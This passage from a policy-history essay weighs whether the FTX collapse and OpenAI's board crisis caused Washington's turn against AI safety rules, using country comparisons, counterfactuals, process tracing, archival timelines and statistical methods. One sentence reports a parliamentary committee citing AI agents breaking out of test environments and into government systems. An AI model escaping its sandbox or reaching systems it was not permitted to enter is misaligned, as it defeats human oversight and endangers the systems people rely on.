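The data can't show when governments turned. The speeches concern AI and work, and someone who favours subsidies for AI in factories may also want strict tests for dangerous models. The series also begins two months after FTX failed, so it has no baseline from before the collapse, and the main results combine more than three years of speeches. South Korea is not in the sample. The study is good evidence that enthusiasm for AI was widespread among politicians, but not that it had recently grown.

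### Were they only following Washington?

From November 2024 onward, other governments knew that Trump would be president and that he had promised to repeal EO 14110. They had reasons to follow him, since strict rules might provoke a trade dispute or persuade AI companies to invest in America instead. Governments that copied Washington are not independent cases. If the scandals had influenced American policy, they could also have indirectly influenced policy in London and Brussels.

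The table separates what each government did before the American election from what it did afterwards.

| Government | Effective altruism as a public issue | Before 5 November 2024 | After 5 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, from 2023 | Commissions opportunity plan while promising a frontier AI law | Publishes plan, renames institute, delays law |
| France | Very little | Opposes binding rules on foundation models; commission calls for investment | Announces €109 billion at Paris summit |
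| EU | Among specialists | Agrees AI Act; Draghi criticises its burden | Drops liability directive; delays high-risk duties |
| Canada | Little | C$2.4 billion for AI, with 2 per cent for safety | Bill lapses; minister plays down regulation |
| Japan | Little | Voluntary guidelines; draft law with penalties | Promotion law without penalties |
| South Korea | Little | Co-hosts Seoul summit | Passes law with light duties |

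Before the election, governments mostly added promises of money, computing power and growth plans to their safety agenda, while continuing to build safety institutes and negotiate rules. Most of the dropped, delayed or weakened rules are in the last column. The objection about copying is therefore strong on the removal of rules, where it matters most, because the American turn included removing rules as well as promoting AI.

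In Britain, Kyle narrowed the institute's remit three days after Vance complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, a trade-press report in Computing, presented the new name as a sign that Britain would follow the United States toward lighter regulation. But British officials had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because they thought it did not address national security enough, which was not the American complaint. Kyle may have followed Washington on the name while keeping most of the programme, which would also explain why he insisted that the work would stay the same.

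Officials might also have anticipated a Trump victory before November. Kyle commissioned Clifford's plan less than three weeks after the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order. But he had good domestic reasons for a growth plan, since Labour had just won an election promising to revive the economy. Anticipation explains the French position even less well, because that position became public eleven days after Biden signed EO 14110, when Washington was moving toward stricter oversight.

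Events in late 2026 suggest that other governments could also diverge from Washington's rhetoric. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, began in July by creating an AI Taskforce to pursue growth and better public services, but he also moved the AI Security Institute into the centre of government (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*). In October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The same month, ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect and test the systems of AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over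 foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026).

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop dangerous ones among the gaps in British law. It also cited recent cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems.

Then a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human control. He announced that he would seek an international AI safety agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain led the G20 the following year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier to ask how worried he was and what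 governments should do. American officials had spent much of September attacking the philosophy they associated with Amodei's company.

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who credited the cyberattack and a letter from the AI Security Institute with changing Burnham's mind. If that is right, Britain's policy in 2026 followed incidents and expert advice, much as American policy had after Mythos. The two governments were responding to many of the same events, so Burnham's change of mind is only partial evidence that they acted independently. It does show that a prime minister could still take up effective altruists' central worry after years of press stories about them in Westminster.

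The French position of November 2023 is the hardest to explain as copying the United States. It came before the board crisis and a year before Trump's election, it concerned binding rules as well as investment, and the motive was economic. American officials could have acted from the same motive, since they had far more AI companies to protect than Macron did. But so could Biden, and he signed EO 14110 anyway. Economic interest can explain why a government without an effective-altruist scandal would resist AI rules, but not why the United States changed its policy when it did.

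## Would the federal turn have come without the scandals?

Trump promised to revoke EO 14110 as early as 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed it. At a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he told supporters he would "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one" (Trump 2023). The Republican platform repeated the promise seven months later, but because Trump first made it in 2023, nothing that happened in 2024 can have prompted it. FTX had collapsed a year before the rally, and OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman fifteen days before it, so the timing does not rule out either scandal as a cause.

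Trump made the promise while complaining about free speech, just after claiming that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to using AI against Americans for their political speech. He did not mention AI catastrophe, effective altruism or OpenAI in that passage. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reported the promise as a defence of free speech, and added that some people thought the order was government overreach.

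### Rival causes and their dates

| Date | Possible cause | Early enough to prompt the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | Competition with China | Yes |
| Nov 2022 | FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Yes |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden signs EO 14110 | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | Investors and trade groups object to the order | Yes |
| 17 Nov 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Yes, by fifteen days |
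| 14 Dec 2023 | Andreessen's firm says it will fund candidates | No |
| June–July 2024 | Technology donors rally to Trump | No |
| 5 Nov 2024 | Trump wins the election | No |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | No |

Competition with China began before either scandal. In 2019 Trump became the first president to sign an executive order on AI, which told agencies to prioritise research, and Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China a month before FTX failed. Opponents of EO 14110 often mentioned China. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order risked "ceding America's technological edge to competitors like China". But Biden faced the same competitor and signed the order. Rivalry with China helps explain why both parties wanted faster progress in AI, but it is a much weaker explanation for why only one of them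 wanted the order revoked.

DeepSeek's release cannot explain the promise, which came more than thirteen months earlier. The release may have hardened the policy that followed, since Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry within a week.

Industry opposition fits the dates better. TechNet, another trade group, and several think tanks had attacked the order since its introduction, according to TIME, and Andreessen's firm complained to Biden four days after he signed it. Trump could therefore have heard the industry's arguments before he spoke in Iowa. Most of the industry's money came afterwards. Twelve days after the rally, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would get involved in politics "for the first time" and back candidates who shared its optimism about technology. He objected to regulating "math, FLOPs", a reference to the order's computing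 threshold.

OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying Washington on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. In June 2024 Trump said on a podcast that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million, adding that they had "never been into doing that". Earlier that month, Sacks had co-hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that reportedly raised about the same amount. Musk endorsed Trump in mid-July and then spent more than $250 million helping him and other Republicans.

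Trump made the promise before these donors backed him, so their money can't have bought it, though it may have persuaded him to keep it. Musk's support for Trump is also hard to explain as an attempt to end AI safety rules, because he backed SB 1047 the month after he endorsed Trump.

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) gave their own reasons in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, three days before the party made its platform public. They objected to regulators' treatment of blockchain and AI companies, pressure on banks to drop startups, blocked acquisitions, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would "absolutely kill" startups and venture capital. They did not mention effective altruism. When they endorsed Trump that month, Andreessen again predicted that the tax would end venture capital, and both men were alarmed by the AI order's computing threshold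 (Fortune, 2024).

On the same podcast, Horowitz read out the platform's promise to repeal the order, said it "sounds like a good plan to me", and mentioned that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. That conversation, reported in another Fortune (2024) article, is the most direct evidence that an opponent of AI safety rules influenced Trump's plans. Andreessen had compared believers in AI catastrophe to a cult a year earlier, so he may well have said something similar at the dinner. But he made that comparison before the OpenAI board crisis, and the investors' stated grievances were mostly about money. *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, also attributed the firm's politics to its interest in nearly untaxed profits and minimal regulation of its companies. The firm would have had that interest without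 FTX or the board crisis.

The party's reasons for repeal changed little between the rally and the inauguration. Rebecca Grant's *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* places the repeal promise in the platform's chapter on the economy, under "Champion Innovation". There the party accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development based on free speech. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, called this an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone by executive order. Nine days after the election, The Washington Times (2024) still described Trump's aims as free expression and market innovation. The White House fact sheet on EO 14179, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), described Trump as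 "fulfilling his promise".

### How far policy had moved before the election

Federal policy was already moving toward promoting AI under Biden. In the Senate roadmap of May 2024, the four senators called for spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. On 24 October, twelve days before the election, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it to military officers (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). FedScoop quoted his warning that the United States risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" if it did not deploy AI faster.

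The competitive aim was in Biden's safety order, EO 14110, from the beginning, eighteen days before the board crisis. An official on the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) explained that Biden had called for the memorandum in the order itself, to keep the country's lead over its rivals while also building safeguards. The speech still sounds like the start of a turn, and the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter control of technology companies, treats it as one, describing Biden's officials as already making the government an "enabler" of the AI industry.

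The memorandum also made AISI the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, the job Lutnick gave the renamed institute eight months later. In his last week in office, Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centres. Shivaram (2025), in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, reported that Trump chose to keep that order. Trump replaced it the following July with his own order on data centres.

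Biden had not removed safety requirements, though. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had produced safeguards for the government's own high-risk uses of AI and a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. The reporting duty was also still in force. So the shift towards more money, more computing power and more talk of China began under Biden, but the repeal of rules came after he left office.

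### What Harris offered

Harris had launched much of the policy that Trump promised to cancel. On 1 November 2023, the day before she attended the Bletchley summit, she announced AISI in a speech in London. There she asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an older man his health insurance was not "existential for him". She accepted that AI might threaten humanity but wanted governments to deal with "the full spectrum of AI risk", and rejected the idea that protecting the public meant giving up innovation.

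As a candidate, Harris said little about AI, and what she did say concerned leadership. In her convention speech in August 2024, she promised that America would lead the world in AI and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". At a fundraiser in September, she promised to encourage AI and digital assets while protecting consumers. In October, Horowitz told his staff that he would donate to groups supporting her as well, which suggests that at least one of Trump's investor allies thought he could work with her. But the Washington Examiner expected her to be criticized, as Biden was, for regulating too much.

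Harris would probably have kept Biden's AI executive order but talked more about opportunity than he did in 2023. She might have given effective altruists' main concern less attention than they wanted, but she had already made that preference clear in her London speech, before the board crisis.

### Explanations that leave the scandals out

Several writers tried to explain the change while it was happening or soon afterwards, and did so without FTX or the OpenAI board.

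| Who | Position | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Wants stricter rules for technology companies | Industry pressure, the race with China, Trump |
| Abiri | Law professor who defends regulation | A belief that safety rules cost national power |
| Air Street Press | Publication of a venture investor | Failed predictions of danger, commercial interest, politics |
| GZERO Media | News outlet on world politics | Silicon Valley figures around Trump |

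AI Now complains that worry about extinction drew attention away from the harm AI companies were already doing. It also argues that this worry brought governments and companies closer together, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and relied on the industry's expertise. When California proposed binding rules in SB 1047, the companies fought them. On this account, the safety movement weakened regulation by winning voluntary cooperation instead of binding rules, and its scandals were irrelevant.

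Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks it spread because companies prefer freedom and politicians prefer simple stories. He argues that the belief is false because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, too fast for deregulation to produce a lasting lead. The belief can still change policy even if he is right.

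Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, written between the election and the inauguration, took a more favourable view of the change. It argued that the safety camp had already won much of what it wanted, including testing institutes, and that many of the most alarming predictions had not come true. It also said that companies needed to make money and presented themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return became more likely. It pointed out that large companies opposed or tried to weaken SB 1047, which would be odd if AI safety had been their scheme to hurt smaller rivals. GZERO Media noted that Trump had surrounded himself with people like Sacks and Musk.

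These writers disagree about whether regulation is good, but they all leave out the scandals, which is some evidence that the scandals did not cause the federal turn. The evidence would be stronger if they had tested the scandals as a cause and rejected them. It would also have been hard for any of them to see a change of mind among a few campaign advisers.

### Changing one thing at a time

A fair counterfactual changes one event and follows the consequences, including the inconvenient ones. If it removes the OpenAI board crisis, it can't also assume that Andreessen supports AI regulation.

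The board crisis could easily have been avoided. The outside directors needed Sutskever's vote, which he regretted within days, and he could have refused. For FTX, the counterfactual is that the fraud happened but Bankman-Fried had never heard of effective altruism. This removes the movement's embarrassment and his grants, but keeps the crypto crackdown. The election could plausibly have gone the other way too. Harris would have won if she had carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which she lost by about 230,000 votes in total.

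The table gives the likely position at the end of 2025 in each of the four cases.

| | EO 14110 | AISI | Federal law on powerful models | Official tone | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trump, scandals** (what happened) | Revoked on first day | Renamed; keeps testing | None | Dominance; attacks on Anthropic and safety donors | Known |
| **Trump, no scandals** | Revoked, probably on first day | Narrower remit, probably a new name | None | Dominance; perhaps milder attacks | High on the order, medium on AISI, low on tone |
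| **Harris, scandals** | Kept, though courts might limit it | Keeps name and role | Perhaps a law establishing AISI; no licensing | Safety and competition together | High on the order, medium on the rest |
| **Harris, no scandals** | Kept, with the same risk | Keeps name and role | Slightly better chance of an AISI law | Much the same | Medium |

A Harris presidency with the scandals is the scenario with the best evidence, because something very close to it happened. Biden governed for fourteen months after the board crisis, and his officials kept the order, expanded AISI and hired Christiano to lead its safety work. Harris would have inherited those officials and programmes, but also a difficult Congress. Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 election, so Democrats would have needed three more, plus the vice-president's casting vote, to control the chamber. In July 2024, TIME counted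 over 80 AI bills in Congress and considered none likely to become law soon.

Trump and his party complained about censorship, barriers to innovation and left-wing ideas, and they could have made the same complaints without the scandals. Vance said at a Senate hearing in July 2024 that "preemptive overregulation" would entrench the companies already leading the market, and Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that had nothing to do with effective altruism. What would have happened to AISI is less certain. Trump might have left its name alone if nobody had taught his advisers to distrust its staff, although Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name under a Labour government.

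Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the scandals Trump would have had a 95% chance of revoking the order and Harris a 5% chance. Electing Trump instead of Harris would then raise the chance of repeal by 90 percentage points. The scandals could raise Trump's own chance of revoking the order by at most 5 points, so to have a large effect on the repeal, they would have had to help elect him. Each percentage point they added to his chance of winning would add 0.9 points to the chance of repeal.

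The scandals are unlikely to have affected the 2024 election through AI. Fortune's comparison of the candidates noted that AI was not a top concern for voters, and Trump mentioned it once in a 92-minute convention speech, when he said how much electricity it would need. The crypto crackdown after FTX is a more plausible route, but it does not depend on effective altruism.

The 95 per cent is the number a critic should attack, because it assumes that Trump would have promised the repeal anyway.

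### The best case for the scandals

The critic can first point out that Trump made his promise in Iowa about two weeks after Altman's dismissal. Less than two weeks later, Horowitz announced his firm's entry into politics, and on the same day leaders of the House science committee criticised AI safety research. Perhaps the crisis convinced people around Trump that the order was the work of a discredited movement.

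Biden's order and the OpenAI board crisis were only eighteen days apart, so the timing of a promise made in early December does little to show which one prompted it. Fortune reported only that Trump began signalling his opposition "soon after" Biden signed. If he did so before 17 November, the board crisis cannot have prompted it. If he did so afterwards, his words in Iowa still suggest that his concern was censorship. There is no sign that he or his advisers were thinking about OpenAI's directors when they settled on the promise.

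A slower version of the argument starts with FTX. Most of Bankman-Fried's publicly disclosed donations went to Democrats, so his fraud may have made effective altruists look like a Democratic interest group and driven Republicans away from AI safety. Some Republicans probably did form that impression. But Moskovitz was also a large Democratic donor, so they would have had the same reason for suspicion without the fraud.

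Republicans who cared about AI risk also didn't abandon the issue as a group. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined two colleagues from outside their party in proposing federal oversight of models that could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Hawley invited Toner to testify that September. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, the group Colson runs, 75 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the question, but the result doesn't suggest that Republicans had become unusually hostile to caution about AI.

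The industry did not break completely with the safety camp either. In October 2024, eleven months after the crisis, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make AISI permanent. Companies were still willing to support the institute, even as they resisted duties they disliked and OpenAI's position hardened over that year.

Their letter suggests a better argument for the critic. A president can revoke an executive order in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law. If the scandals kept AI safety advocates from getting a statute in 2024, they would have made Trump's turn easier without changing his mind. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have given AISI a basis in law, but Congress never passed it. With that law in place, Lutnick could not have renamed or reshaped the institute so freely.

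This is plausible, and it is probably the largest effect the scandals could have had on federal institutions. But most AI bills failed, and some Republicans opposed new regulation on principle, so the claim still needs evidence that this bill failed because of effective altruism. The law would also have protected only a testing institute, and Trump could still have revoked EO 14110 and ended the reporting duty on the same day.

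The scandals might instead have made the administration harsher. The closest thing to a link before the inauguration is an opinion column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, that criticized Biden's order for including "hypothetical existential risks" along with equity and climate change. The columnist disliked the idea itself and did not need a scandal to reject it. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz began investigating an AI non-profit over possible misuse of public money, and AI Now considers the investigation part of a wider Republican effort against groups that wanted laws like SB 1047. Sacks's use of Bankman-Fried's name that autumn is better evidence, because the fraud was part of his attack.

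It is hard to say how much harsher the scandals made the administration, because it was harsh toward many of its opponents. AI Now's list of the administration's actions includes firing Democratic members of the FTC and cutting the staff of agencies that enforce existing laws. Those people had no connection to FTX or OpenAI's board, and Trump's officials treated some of them worse than they treated Anthropic in 2025, when the government was still buying the company's software.

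## What evidence could settle the question?

Most of what we know about the federal turn comes from public speeches, orders and press reports, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about private reasons. The claims that the scandals hardened the administration, or kept AISI from being established in law, are about what a few hundred aides, lobbyists and congressional staff read and said to one another between late 2022 and early 2025. Some of their messages are already available on request, some may come out in the 2030s, and some will probably never be public.

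### Tests for a single case

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the OpenAI board crisis. Political scientists who study single events face the same limit, so they often use process tracing, which means looking within the case for evidence that each explanation should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts tests of this evidence by whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

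Failing a *hoop test* eliminates a claim, but passing it proves little. Finding a *smoking gun* nearly proves the claim, while not finding one weakens it only somewhat. A *doubly decisive* test can either nearly prove the claim or eliminate it, depending on the result, and a *straw in the wind* can do neither. The table applies the four tests to one narrow claim, that Altman's dismissal prompted Trump's promise of 2 December 2023 to cancel EO 14110.

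| Test | Example | If the evidence fits | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An adviser mocked OpenAI's board on a podcast that week | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The campaign had not settled on the promise before 17 November | Survives | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | An aide added the line to the speech and cited the board | Nearly proved | Somewhat weaker |
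| Doubly decisive | A full drafting history showing when the line appeared and every reason given for it | Proved, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

The hoop test is worth trying first because a single dated document could rule out the hypothesis. If a draft from 10 November already contained the promise to repeal the order, the board crisis did not prompt that promise. The crisis might still have helped the repeal in another way, such as by discouraging Republicans in Congress from defending the order, but that claim would need its own tests.

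Collier warns that the four categories are a rough guide, since the same document can be a smoking gun or a straw in the wind depending on what else the researcher knows. In a 2019 addendum he also adopts the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude one another. For example, an email in which an adviser says he hates regulation supports a rival cause, but he could also have become bolder about saying so after November 2023. Only evidence that he would have acted the same way at about the same time without the scandals counts against their having contributed.

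### What each reading should have left behind

| Where to look | Necessary cause | Contributing cause | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign emails and drafts | Aides accept EO 14110 until the scandal, then turn against it | Aides already dislike it, and the scandal hurries or hardens them | Aides settle on repeal for other reasons and ask for attack lines later |
| Notes of meetings in agencies and Congress | Offices drop AI safety groups soon after a scandal | Some offices cancel meetings, or a few members withdraw support | Meetings continue as before |
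| Lobbying messages | Companies stop accepting rules and start fighting them | The old objections, plus the scandal, and reports that it moved someone | The scandal appears whenever a bill is close to passing, and moves nobody |
| Interviews | "We would have kept the order" | A particular vote, clause or date that changed | "We would have done it anyway, and the name was useful" |

The entries in the last two columns of the lobbying row are the hardest to tell apart. A lobbyist who mentions Bankman-Fried to a senator's staff has used the label on either reading. The readings differ in how the staff respond, and a lobbyist's own report that the mention worked is weak evidence because lobbyists want to impress their clients.

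The failed bill to give AISI a basis in law is a better subject for interviews than the repeal of EO 14110. Few people have asked why it failed, and the staff who negotiated it in 2024 should still remember who objected. An interviewer should ask them why the bill stalled before mentioning effective altruism. Since September 2026, officials have had a political reason to say that the movement was the enemy all along, and people who worked for AI safety groups may prefer to blame a scandal for a defeat that had more ordinary causes. Messages written in 2024 are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

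### Who holds the records, and when they open

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official papers public property. According to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*, people can request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) five years after an administration ends, but a president may keep some kinds closed for up to twelve, including confidential advice between a president and his advisers or among the advisers. A memo telling Trump that effective altruists had written Biden's order would fall into that category.

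| Records | Period | When people can request them |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 2017–2021 | Since 20 January 2026 |
| Biden's White House | 2021–2025 | January 2030; confidential advice perhaps not until 2037 |
| Trump's second term | 2025–2029 | January 2034; confidential advice perhaps not until 2041 |
| Commerce Department, including AISI | Whole period | Now, with exemptions |
| Congress | Whole period | No right of request; House committees generally keep files closed for 30 years and Senate committees for 20 |
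| Trump's campaign and transition | 2022–January 2025 | No right of request |

Trump's first-term papers are useful because they end before both the FTX and OpenAI board scandals. The Trump Presidential Library's *Research Questions* lists them as open to requests since January 2026. In November 2020, Trump's budget office told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper AI innovation. Michael Kratsios, then the administration's chief technology officer, returned in 2025 as Trump's science adviser, one of the officials EO 14179 put in charge of reviewing Biden's policies. If his papers from 2020 show that he already opposed the kind of reporting duty Biden later imposed, neither scandal can have caused that view.

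The second-term dates depend on a lawsuit. In April 2026 the Justice Department advised that the Act is unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply" with it (The Spokesman-Review, *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*). The White House said it would keep preserving records and that staff could not delete emails from its system. A federal judge, John Bates, then ruled against the administration (KJZZ 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). His order requires officials to comply while the case continues, according to American Oversight, one of the plaintiffs (2026, *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court*). Appeals judges questioned the government's lawyer sharply on 16 October (Foretek 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). If the administration eventually wins,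 the papers will belong to Trump, and he could keep them closed well beyond 2041.

Even the release of every government record would leave out the most important documents. Trump was a private citizen when he promised to cancel Biden's order, so the drafts of his Iowa speech belong to his campaign. Most messages within his transition team are also private, although any that its members sent to agencies should be in the agencies' files. Lawsuits sometimes make private evidence public before archives open government records. Musk's case against OpenAI put sworn testimony about the board crisis on the record two and a half years after the crisis, whereas Biden's White House papers from the same week stay closed until 2030.

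Researchers could easily search the lobbying messages that are already public. In April 2023 a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable and received more than 1,400. In February 2024 it asked for comments on openly released models. The board crisis happened between the two requests, so a researcher could check whether any companies or trade groups that answered both began to mention effective altruism, FTX or OpenAI's directors. The White House also published more than 10,000 comments from early 2025 on its AI Action Plan. Those came too late to have caused EO 14179, but they would show how far the label had spread among lobbyists eight months before Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Organisations write such comments for publication, so even if the label is absent there, they may have used it in private.

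### Weighing the evidence with numbers

Collier teaches process tracing with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night and the guard dog does not bark. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief. The inference works because the dog would very probably have barked at a stranger. Whether silence is evidence depends on how much noise each explanation would lead us to expect, and Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact:

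posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly we favour one explanation over another before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, notes that the four tests draw informally on the same logic. Passing a smoking-gun test gives a very high likelihood ratio, and failing a hoop test gives one close to zero.

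The official documents and speeches that accompanied the turn in early 2025 do not mention the scandals. An example with invented probabilities shows how this omission could affect the odds that the scandals contributed to the turn rather than only supplying a label. The example starts at even odds. It assumes that the chance of no mention was 0.9 if the scandals only supplied a label and 0.7 if they contributed, since officials whom a scandal had influenced might have mentioned it but usually wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78, so the odds that the scandals contributed fall to 0.78 to 1, which is a probability of 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 44 per cent.

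Suppose someone finds a campaign memo from late November 2023 that cites the OpenAI board as a reason to promise repeal, and that the chance of such a memo existing and coming to light is 0.2 if the scandals contributed and 0.02 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of a contributing cause rise to 7.8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent, which more than offsets the lack of such evidence in the public documents.

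That result depends mostly on the 0.02, which could be too low. Campaign aides collect material to use against opponents, and one might cite the board in a memo about a promise the candidate had already decided to make. If the chance of finding the memo on the label reading were 0.1 instead, the final probability would be only 61 per cent. A memo's date matters because it affects this chance. The memo about effective altruism that circulated in the White House in September 2026 is about equally likely on either reading, because by then officials were openly looking for things to say against the movement.

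EO 14179, its fact sheet, Vance's speech, Lutnick's statement and the action plan all leave out the scandals, but their silence should also not be counted five times, because they came from one administration with one set of talking points. Once we know that the first left out FTX, the silence of the other four is hardly surprising, so their likelihood ratios should be close to 1. Applying the ratio of 0.78 to all five would wrongly lower the probability to 22 per cent.

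If a thorough search of the campaign's files found no such memo, the probability would fall only from 44 per cent to about 39. It should not change at all if no memo has turned up because nobody has been able to open the files. For readers who think even odds are too generous, a prior probability of 20 per cent would rise to about 66 per cent given both the silence and the memo.

### Counting hearings and speeches

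Statistical methods avoid the problem of private motives by measuring behaviour. An *interrupted time series* follows some quantity, such as the monthly share of congressional speeches about AI that dwell on its dangers, and checks whether it jumped or changed direction at a known date:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Y is the quantity in month t, and T is the month of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the sudden change in level at the event, β₃ is the change in trend afterwards, and ε is all other month-to-month variation. If the board crisis turned Congress against AI safety, β₂ or β₃ should be clearly negative when T is November 2023.

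The method works only if no other event happened at about the same time. FTX failed and ChatGPT appeared in the same month, so in monthly data D is identical for both and their effects cannot be separated. Even in weekly data, the two are less than three weeks apart, with Thanksgiving in between. Biden's order and the board crisis were only eighteen days apart. A model with separate terms for FTX, ChatGPT, Biden's order, the board crisis and the election would have to estimate twelve coefficients from the 26 monthly figures between FTX's bankruptcy and EO 14179. Those figures contain less information than 26 independent ones would, because each month's debate strongly resembles the last. Adding years of earlier data would give a better estimate of the normal trend but would not separate the effects of these events.

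Another difficulty is that the speakers changed. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, less than two months after FTX failed, which let them choose the subjects of hearings and most of the witnesses. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) trained classifiers to guess a questioner's party from the wording of a question in a hearing, and reached 59 per cent accuracy, 8 points above the baseline. Accuracy also varied with whether one party controlled the government. The language of hearings can therefore shift after an election even if no member of Congress has changed their mind.

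The ready-made collections of hearings also stop too early. *C-QUERI* has transcripts of 16,130 hearings available by April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024, a period that includes both scandals but ends just as the turn was beginning. Official transcripts can take months or years to appear, and only a few from 2023 were available when the collection was built. Its code has been published, so others could extend it.

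Researchers could also improve on counting words. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policy texts on how much they emphasise safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. A series of such scores would distinguish a text that had dropped social harms from one that had dropped weapons, which counts of "risk" and "safety" can't do. The scores measure emphasis, not motive, so they could date the turn more precisely but couldn't explain it.

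A more promising version would compare congressional offices instead of months. Some offices had AI fellows from the Horizon programme in 2023 and others did not. If Politico's reports on the programme and then the board crisis made members wary, members with fellows should have changed their votes, or the bills they sponsored, more than similar members without them. Anything that reached every office equally, such as ChatGPT, would cancel out. But the offices with fellows were already the ones most interested in AI, and there were so few of them that one senator's change of mind could decide the result.

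### A synthetic United States

A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of several real countries, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the United States before the event. Researchers then measure how far the United States departs from that average afterwards. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used this method to estimate how California's 1988 tobacco programme affected smoking. It compared California with a weighted average of other states, matched on nearly two decades of cigarette sales from before the programme.

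AI policy has no such history, because few governments had an AI policy worth measuring before November 2022. Two or three years of strategy papers are not enough to show that a mixture of Britain, Canada and Japan behaves like the United States, and no mixture of countries can reproduce one with most of the leading AI companies. The method also requires comparison countries that the event didn't affect, but news of the scandals reached them too. If Trump's election then frightened their governments into weaker rules, the synthetic United States would also shift toward weaker rules, and the calculation would understate any effect the scandals had in Washington.

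The small number of countries also limits this test. Researchers usually judge the result by pretending that each comparison country had the scandal and checking whether any of them shows an equally large gap. With the six governments compared earlier, the American gap could at best be the largest of seven. That would happen by chance one time in seven, or about 14 per cent, well above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The gap would still combine the effects of the scandals and the election.

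### An experiment on the label

Only an experiment could remove the confusion over timing entirely. Researchers would show everyone the same proposal, for instance that developers must test powerful models before release, and tell a randomly chosen half that effective altruists support it. Since chance decides who sees the label, any difference in support between the halves comes from the label or from chance. Suppose half the people support the proposal without the label and the researchers want an 80 per cent probability of detecting a fall to 45 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is

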